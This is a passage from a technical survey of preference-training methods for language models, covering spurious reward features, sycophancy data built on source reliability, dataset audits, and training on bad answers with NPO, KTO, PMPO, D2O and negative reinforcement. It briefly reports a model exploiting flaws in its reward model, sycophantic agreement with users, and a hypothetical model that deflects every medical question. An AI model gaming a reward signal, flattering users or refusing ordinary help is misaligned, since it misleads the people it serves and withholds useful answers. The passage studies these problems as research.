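| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 2,416 | 1,723 |

The ties contributed little, since the AlpacaEval score was still 51.7% without them. The drop on reasoning is a real drawback. Liu and colleagues suggest it happened because irrelevant features matter less in maths and code. Another possible reason is that the new pairs mostly teach relevance. For example, an answer telling the warfarin patient that ibuprofen is fine ranks above any answer about goldfish, so the model learns nothing from that pair about whether ibuprofen is safe for the patient.

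The method also can't remove a spurious feature that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with a claim the user makes. Borrowed answers seldom address that claim, so they rarely provide examples in which an answer that corrects the user is preferred to one that agrees.

### Listing the good qualities instead of the bad ones

Much of the work since then has tried to separate the qualities that should cause a high reward from those that merely accompany it. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods such as RRM, which weaken the influence of spurious features, from methods that strengthen that of intended ones.

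Some weakening methods require the developer to name the feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalises a reward model if its internal representations of, say, short and long answers differ in distribution. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) targeted length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each bias, they took pairs in which neither answer showed it, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained reward models further on the edited pairs.

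The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of test comparisons before this training and 32.5% afterwards. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vague answers and 17.1 points for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not overvalued these before and now undervalued them. People often prefer a list, so whether a feature is spurious can depend on the question. The new pairs also differ in more than jargon, since the rejected answer was already the worse one before GPT-4o added the jargon. Pairing an answer with a jargon-filled copy of itself would isolate the bias better.

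Nobody can name every feature of an answer, but Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that the list of features that make an answer good is much shorter. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, and then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of those qualities. The method pairs each rewrite with its original and labels the better version as preferred.

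These rewrites have side effects too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Clarity about warfarin is worthless in reply to a question about goldfish, so the reward model learns that the extra length is worth nothing by itself. The loss on a tie is

> tie loss = −1/2 × [ log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d) ]

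where d is the difference between the two scores. It is smallest when d is zero.

When reward models built on Gemma 2 9B compared two answers directly, an ordinary one was right on 81.2% of RewardBench, RRM on 82.5% and Crome on 87.8%. When they scored each answer separately, Crome led RRM by only 2 points and did worse on difficult chat. Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve a text's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code, though it had not trained on any of them. This is good evidence that a developer can make a reward model more robust to features nobody listed. The theorem behind Crome gives weaker support, because it assumes that changing a good quality never changes a spurious one, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that it can.

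*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not, then filters out the second part.

### Varying the fact that should decide

For some behaviours, the right answer depends on the situation, and a model can't learn this from edits to the answer alone. When the patient replies that someone else said ibuprofen was fine, the model should probably hold its position if that person was a neighbour and reconsider if it was the hospital pharmacist.

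Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, argue that typical training against sycophancy can't teach a model to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, because the labels depend only on whether the user cites a source or merely insists. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on data labeled this way, giving different weights to the examples in which the model should change its answer.

| Weight on changing the answer | Follows a reliable source | Rejects a source no better than chance |
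|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |
| No training | 67% | 52% |

The weight only changed how readily the model accepted what it was told. The untrained model could partly tell the two sources apart, and training destroyed that ability.

They then built data in which reliability decides the label. The model has evidence for an answer, which it should believe with probability p. A source contradicts that answer and states that its own claim is right with probability r. This divides the odds in favour of the model's answer, p / (1 − p), by r / (1 − r), so the model should change its answer exactly when r is greater than p. For example, suppose r is 0.75. If p is 0.8, the odds fall from 4 to 4/3, and the model should keep its answer. If p is 0.7, they fall from 2.33 to 0.78, and it should switch. Because the correct response to the same source depends on p, the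 model can't succeed by memorising which values of r to trust.

| Training | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| None, with the rule stated in the prompt | 72% |
| SFT on the correct responses | 50% |
| DPO, each question used with both kinds of source | 85% |
| DPO, different questions for the two kinds of source | 80% |
| IPO, a related preference loss | 86% |

In the fifth row, the model did nearly as well even though no question appeared with both a source worth following and one worth ignoring. Apparently the examples do not have to come in matched sets, as long as the deciding variable varies across the dataset and the labels change with it. SFT failed, which is evidence that the rejected responses were necessary here.

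*PairPref* (2026) uses a similar design for testing. It keeps a user's known preference and request the same and changes only the situation, so that the assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other.

### Whether narrow contrasts generalise

A model trained on a narrow contrast may learn an equally narrow rule. Yang and Yeung trained a model on examples that gave a source's reliability as a decimal. Its decisions were correct 81% of the time when reliability was given as a percentage, 43% when the source was described as "correct on about 3 of 4" cases, and 66% for reliability values that had not appeared in training. When an independent audit contradicted the source's claim about its own reliability, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A dishonest source could therefore exploit the training by overstating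 its reliability.

Developers can respond by keeping the intended difference narrow and varying everything else. Yang and Yeung suggest adding cases where an audit and a claim conflict, and more number formats would presumably help too. Crome combined narrow edits with a wide range of questions and did well on changes that were not in its training data, which supports this approach. But a developer has to anticipate what to vary, which brings back part of the problem of listing features.

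Properties that both answers share can also cause problems, because they do not cancel out perfectly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) describes pairs of short answers that expressed opposing values. Models trained on these pairs wrote answers too brief to weigh the trade-offs, so the researchers had to expand both answers in each pair.

### Auditing one dataset

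Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs in which a stronger model edited answers about medicines, and wants to know whether the pairs teach accuracy. The numbers below are invented, but the steps would suit most preference datasets.

1. **Measure the intended difference.** A grader scores every answer for accuracy. *RubricOpt* (2026) summarises such scores by the average gap, the share of pairs with any gap, and the share in which the gap agrees with the label. Here the chosen answer is more accurate in 6,000 pairs, equally accurate in 3,000 and less accurate in 1,000.
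2. **Predict the label from style alone.** A classifier sees only length, lists, bold text and similar counts, and the developer tests it on new prompts, one subject at a time. Here it is right 78% of the time. A quick first check is to take the pairs in which only one answer has a list and count how often that answer won. Bharadwaj and colleagues got 65.5% for a popular dataset. To make sure the audit can detect a shortcut, the developer can plant one, as Liu and colleagues did by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen answers.
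3. **Train on the pairs, then swap the labels and train again.** A behaviour that moves in opposite directions in the two runs depends on the labels. One that moves the same way in both comes from training on these texts at all.
4. **Train on pairs with no intended difference.** These are the 3,000 equally accurate pairs with their original labels. Any effect must come from something other than accuracy, or from errors in the grading.
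5. **Run SFT on the chosen answers.** If this works equally well, the rejected answers have added nothing.

Every run should use the same number of examples, here 3,000, because the amount of data can matter more than which pairs it contains. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) is a good example of such controls. It kept the prompts, training recipe and amount of data fixed, changed only the answers, and trained three models per condition, so it could trace changes in untargeted behaviours to the form of the answers.

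| Training | Wrong advice | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 120 words |
| Original labels | 22% | 210 words |
| Swapped labels | 34% | 70 words |
| Equally accurate pairs only | 26% | 205 words |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 23% | 150 words |

The eight-point drop in wrong advice between the first two rows is weak evidence that the intended difference worked, because SFT lowers wrong advice by seven points without any rejected answers, and pairs with no difference in accuracy lower it by four. Answer length rises almost as much without the intended difference as with it, and falls when the labels are swapped, so the labels mainly train the model to write more.

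The developer could have the stronger model write both sides by introducing one medical error into each of its own edits and using the damaged version as the rejected answer. In a second audit, the style classifier's accuracy should be close to 50%, and the answers should stay near their original length while wrong advice still becomes less frequent. The developer should also measure sycophancy and refusals in every run, because a style classifier can miss the features that transmit these behaviors from one model to another.

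## Training on examples labelled as bad

A developer can label each answer good or bad on its own, as users do when they press thumbs-down, instead of comparing answers in pairs. Two harmful answers to the same prompt can then both be labelled bad, so developers can train on "neither" verdicts, and a fault that both answers share no longer cancels out.

Labels of this kind are common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in users' replies to chatbots, such as "that's wrong". They found 101 cases in a sample of 300 conversations, only nine of them positive. An automatic search of a million conversations found about 174,000 cases, with around 15 negative for each positive. The search is rough, since it counts a rephrased question as negative feedback, and fewer than half of its finds matched the researchers'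 own labels in a test.

### Lowering a probability without an anchor

The simplest way to train on a bad answer is to reverse SFT and minimise log π(y | x). This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, whereas the ordinary SFT loss reaches its minimum of zero when the probability reaches one. The updates also don't shrink as the bad answer becomes less likely. A step of size 1 lowers the logit of a bad token with probability p by 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the token is almost impossible. Because the same parameters serve every prompt, continued training against one answer eventually damages the others.

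The loss also doesn't specify which answers should gain the probability taken from the bad one. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Sydney" 60% of the time, "Melbourne" 30% and "Canberra" 10%, and a user marks "Sydney" as bad. One step lowers the logit of "Sydney" by 0.4 and raises the other two logits by their answers' probabilities, 0.3 and 0.1. "Sydney" falls to 44%, "Melbourne" rises to 44%, and "Canberra", the correct answer, rises only to 12%.

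*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss a floor. The method, NPO, was designed for removing knowledge from a model, and amounts to DPO with the chosen answer deleted:

> NPO loss = (2/β) × log( 1 + ( π(bad | x) / π_ref(bad | x) )^β )

This loss can't go below zero, and its push weakens as the bad answer becomes rarer than it was under the reference model. The rate of weakening depends on β. When the answer has become a thousand times rarer, the push is at 0.2% of its starting strength if β is 1, but still at 67% if β is 0.1. In the Australian example, NPO would eventually stop pushing on "Sydney", but it would still favour "Melbourne".

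### KTO

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loss function for answers individually labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it.

> loss on a good answer = λ_D × ( 1 − sigmoid( β (r − z₀) ) )
>
> loss on a bad answer = λ_U × ( 1 − sigmoid( β (z₀ − r) ) )

Here r is log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), the change in the answer's log probability since training began. The reference point, z₀, is the average of this change over answers the model writes itself, and it replaces the paired answer that this data lacks. In practice, developers estimate z₀ by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. If the model makes all polite text more likely, whatever the prompt, r and z₀ rise together and the loss on a polite good answer doesn't improve. To reduce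 the loss, the model has to learn what makes an answer good for its particular prompt.

The sigmoid keeps each loss between zero and λ, so continuing to lower a bad answer's probability reduces the loss very little. It also gives little weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong. This protects against mistaken labels, but the model may fail to learn from hard examples that it needs.

The weights λ_D and λ_U balance the good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the good examples together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones together. With 15 bad examples for each good one, as in the chatbot conversations, λ_D would be 15 to 22.5 times λ_U. They suggest that tasks such as preventing toxicity may need more weight on the bad examples.

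On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO scored 53.5% on school maths problems, against 40.0% for DPO on the same data. With only one answer per prompt, and so no pairs, KTO scored 50.0%. On another model, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers deleted 90% of the good examples. These models are now old, but *MR-Align* (2025) used KTO to make reasoning models more factual.

In one variant, removing z₀ lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 49.0%. In another, replacing the sigmoid with a straight line, so that the loss never levelled off, lowered the score to 6.1%. The second change also affected good examples, but the drop is what one would expect if a floor is essential.

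Most of this data came from preference pairs, with every rejected answer relabelled as bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind this relabelling naive. The short correct answer about warfarin would be labelled bad only because an annotator preferred the long one.

### PMPO

KTO's experiments always included some good examples. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, designed PMPO to work with either kind alone. Training maximises

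> α × average log π(good | x) − (1 − α) × average log π(bad | x) − β × drift from the reference model

The first term is ordinary SFT and the second is SFT in reverse. Setting α to 1 uses only good examples, setting it to 0 uses only bad ones, and values in between use both. The third term averages log( π_ref / π ) over the reference model's outputs, which penalizes the model for becoming less likely to write what the reference model would write.

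With α at 0, a short calculation shows what the anchor does. For one prompt, the objective is, up to a constant, the sum over all answers y of

> ( β π_ref(y) − p_bad(y) ) × log π(y)

where p_bad(y) is the share of the bad examples that are y. If every bracket is positive or zero and at least one is positive, the best model writes each answer with a probability proportional to its bracket. If any bracket is negative, the objective keeps growing as that answer's probability goes to zero, and the instability returns. In the Australian example, the results are as follows.

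| Answers labelled bad | β | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Sydney | 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Sydney | 1.67 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Sydney and Melbourne, as often as the model writes them | 1.11 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

To remove the bad answers exactly, β must equal one divided by their share of the reference model's output, which is 2 when half of the output is bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues used β = 2 for training on bad examples alone, in experiments that usually labelled the worse half of the outputs as bad.

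The anchor moves the probability taken from the bad answers to the reference model's other answers, in their old proportions. So training on negatives alone has an implicit *positive* class, which is whatever the reference model does that nobody has labelled bad, including answering "Melbourne".

The experiments match the calculation. In simulated control tasks such as walking and running, training on bad actions alone worked when β was above 1 and could quickly collapse without the penalty. Training on good actions alone worked at every β tested, including zero. Training the language model Gemma 2B on both kinds of label was faster than training it on either alone. It also led the model to exploit flaws in the reward model that supplied the labels fastest, and the model's results on an independent comparison then got worse.

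### D2O

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, applied the idea to safety. Their method, D2O, uses about 14,000 answers that people had labelled as the more harmful of a pair, and discards the preferred answers, many of which were also toxic. Its positive examples are answers that the model writes itself, partly under instructions to behave morally, and that no person has approved. The loss compares the average change in the log probability of 11 of these answers with the change for the harmful one.

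The table shows results for Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Lower harmfulness scores and higher helpfulness scores are better. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, with ties not counted as wins.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Harmful answers only, SFT in reverse | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
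| Harmful answers only, loss with a floor | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without the moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| DPO on the human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |

D2O clearly beats DPO, which is good evidence that the human-preferred answers in this dataset were poor positive examples. It is weaker evidence that a model can learn from harmful examples alone, because most of the gain disappears without the instructions, which describe what the model should do instead. Helpfulness also fell, as it did with every other method in the table.

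### Reinforcement learning from wrong answers

The most striking later results come from reasoning tasks, where a program can check the final answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems in every pass. They trained it on either only the correct solutions or only the wrong ones, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

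| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

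Penalising wrong solutions worked almost as well as standard training when the model had one attempt at each problem, and it kept the model's solutions varied. Training on correct solutions alone concentrated probability on a few of them, so extra attempts helped less. With 256 attempts per problem on AIME, the methods differed by only a few problems solved.

This method is more stable than SFT in reverse because the model generates its own negative examples. Once it stops making a mistake, that mistake no longer appears in the training data. The average push against a single token with probability p is p × (1 − p), which approaches zero as p does.

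The checker matters just as much. In the Australian example, a checker would reject "Sydney" and "Melbourne" whenever the model wrote them. Averaged over the model's attempts, the logit falls by 0.06 for "Sydney" and 0.03 for "Melbourne", and rises by 0.09 for "Canberra". Only the correct answer gains, because the checker rejects every wrong one. A user who objects to one answer provides far less information than this checker does.

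Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong solutions alone, but not when correct solutions were included at a tenth of their normal weight. They tested only Qwen models, which start out strong at maths. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B rose to 94.0% on MATH after training on wrong solutions, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. Much of the improvement may therefore come from recovering an ability the model already had.

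Later work examines how penalties cause training to collapse. *R³L* (2026) argues that when most attempts fail, the probability taken from likely wrong tokens spreads over the rest of the vocabulary, and the model unlearns structured behaviour. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studied GRPO, a common method that compares several answers to the same prompt. It traced collapse to the parts of penalised answers that come after an opening the current model would hardly ever write. Ignoring those later tokens prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the unlikely token before them did not. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), likelihood displacement was an early warning of collapse, because correct answers were losing probability while the reward was still rising.

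Other researchers are choosing the wrong answers more carefully. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) needs no answer key. The model being trained reads its own solution, writes an instruction that should induce flawed reasoning on that problem, and learns to avoid the reasoning that the instruction produces.

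### Failed demonstrations in robotics

Robots also produce many failures and few verified successes. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on 140,000 recorded attempts at stacking objects, of mixed quality. They labelled individual actions in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. Imitating all the recordings gave a reward of 24, and imitating only the actions labelled good gave 27. Imitating all the recordings while making the bad actions less likely gave 77, and adding the good labels raised this to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

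*Can Agents Learn Safe Behavior From Non-Preferred Demonstrations?*, by Venula, Kuppurajan and colleagues, presents NOPE, a method that starts from a small set of bad demonstrations and a larger unlabelled set that mixes good and bad. NOPE treats every unlabelled segment as preferred to every bad one. It uses these comparisons to learn how valuable each action is, then trains the robot to imitate the unlabelled segments, giving more weight to the valuable ones.

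Many of the comparisons are wrong because unlabelled segments can be bad too, but the errors can average out. Suppose 70% of the unlabelled segments are bad, in the same ways as the labelled ones. Each kind of bad segment is then 0.7 times as common among the preferred, unlabelled segments as among the labelled ones, so it still gets a negative score. Safe behaviour that never appears in the bad demonstrations gets a positive score. But if the labelled failures are all crashes, speeding in the unlabelled set looks like good behaviour.

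On six simulated navigation and movement tasks, NOPE reduced safety violations by an average factor of 1.64 compared with the best competing method on each task, with similar task success. On one navigation task, it achieved higher reward but violated more constraints. The set labelled bad includes both unsafe demonstrations and merely unsuccessful ones, so the label doesn't distinguish between them.

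Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, rank three kinds of behaviour. Good demonstrations are at the top, the learner's own behaviour is in the middle, and bad demonstrations are at the bottom. GAIL, by contrast, uses the learner's unlabelled behaviour only as negatives. Their method, LEOPARD, fits a reward function by treating each trajectory as a choice over everything ranked below it:

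> P(trajectory) = e^( β r(trajectory) ) / ( e^( β r(trajectory) ) + sum of e^( β r(t) ) over every t ranked below it )

The sum covers only recorded trajectories, so nobody has to guess what else a demonstrator could have done. But the ranking is an assumption. In Cliff Walking, a simple game in which the learner must avoid falling off a cliff, a beginner is easily as bad as the bad demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues dropped the comparison between the two for that game.

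LEOPARD beat two existing methods in all four simulated environments, but that comparison used only preferences and good demonstrations. When the researchers varied the mix of feedback, including bad demonstrations gave the best result only in Cliff Walking. Each mix had a limited total amount of feedback, so bad demonstrations replaced other kinds. They may still help when they can be added without reducing other feedback.

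### The "Via Negativa" argument

In the March 2026 position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng argues that developers should mainly teach models what people reject. Cheng reasons that no finite set of comparisons can capture which answer is better, because that depends on who is asking, what they know and how a dozen qualities trade off. Models trained on comparisons therefore learn substitutes, such as agreeing with the user. By contrast, Cheng argues, an answer either breaks a prohibition such as "Do not fabricate citations" or doesn't, and someone can check this without knowing everything else people value. Each new prohibition rules out more answers and never readmits any, until almost everything left is acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's view of science, in which one counterexample refutes a general claim but no number of confirmations proves it.

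Cheng's argument is partly right. People who disagree about the best answer can often agree that an answer is false or dangerous, and a rule that applies to any answer is a much clearer target than a set of comparisons. The experiments Cheng cites are weaker support, because D2O relied on instructed answers as positives and the maths experiments relied on a checker. Cheng interprets KTO's weights as a sign that negative labels carry more information, but the default weights are equal, and KTO's developers usually recommend giving good examples at least as much total weight as bad ones.

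A rule against fabricated citations applies to every possible answer, but a list of fabricated citations covers only the answers on it. Training works from lists of examples unless someone has built a reliable checker. The effects of training also don't accumulate in the way Cheng describes, because probability taken from one answer has to go to others. Penalising "Sydney" made "Melbourne" more likely, and could do so even if earlier training had made "Melbourne" less likely. Some prohibitions also depend on context. Telling someone that ibuprofen is fine for a headache is good advice for many people but dangerous for a patient taking warfarin.

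A model could obey a complete list of prohibitions and still be useless. It could answer every medical question with "Please ask your pharmacist", which contains no falsehood, danger or contradiction. A developer could prohibit unhelpful answers too, but deciding what counts as unhelpful involves the same trade-offs that prohibitions were supposed to avoid. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive preferences, and reserves prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and consistency. That position is more defensible, but it gives up the claim that, with enough prohibitions, any answer that breaks none of them is acceptable.

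### What made the example bad

A label on a single answer applies to everything in it. Suppose an answer wrongly tells a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine, and is also polite and uses bullet points. A thumbs-down doesn't show which of these features was the problem.

What training makes of it depends on the model's other answers. Suppose again that a model scores answers by a weighted sum of features, f, and that it writes each with a probability proportional to e^score. Lowering the log probability of a bad answer then changes the weights, w, by

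> change in w = −step size × ( f(bad) − average f over the model's own answers )

When a bad example has no paired good example, training in effect compares it with the model's average answer. For example, a bad answer to a patient might be polite, give dangerous advice and use bullet points. If 95% of the model's own answers to that patient are polite, 30% give the same dangerous advice and 20% use bullet points, the differences are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.8. Training then barely discourages politeness, but it discourages bullet points slightly more than the dangerous advice.

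More bad examples help if they use bullet points about as often as the model's other answers do. If one group of users reports most of the errors and also dislikes bullet points, more examples only reinforce the wrong lesson that bullet points are bad. An explanation of what was wrong with each answer would help, but only 18 of the 101 pieces of feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found by hand both pointed out a mistake and gave information about how to fix it.
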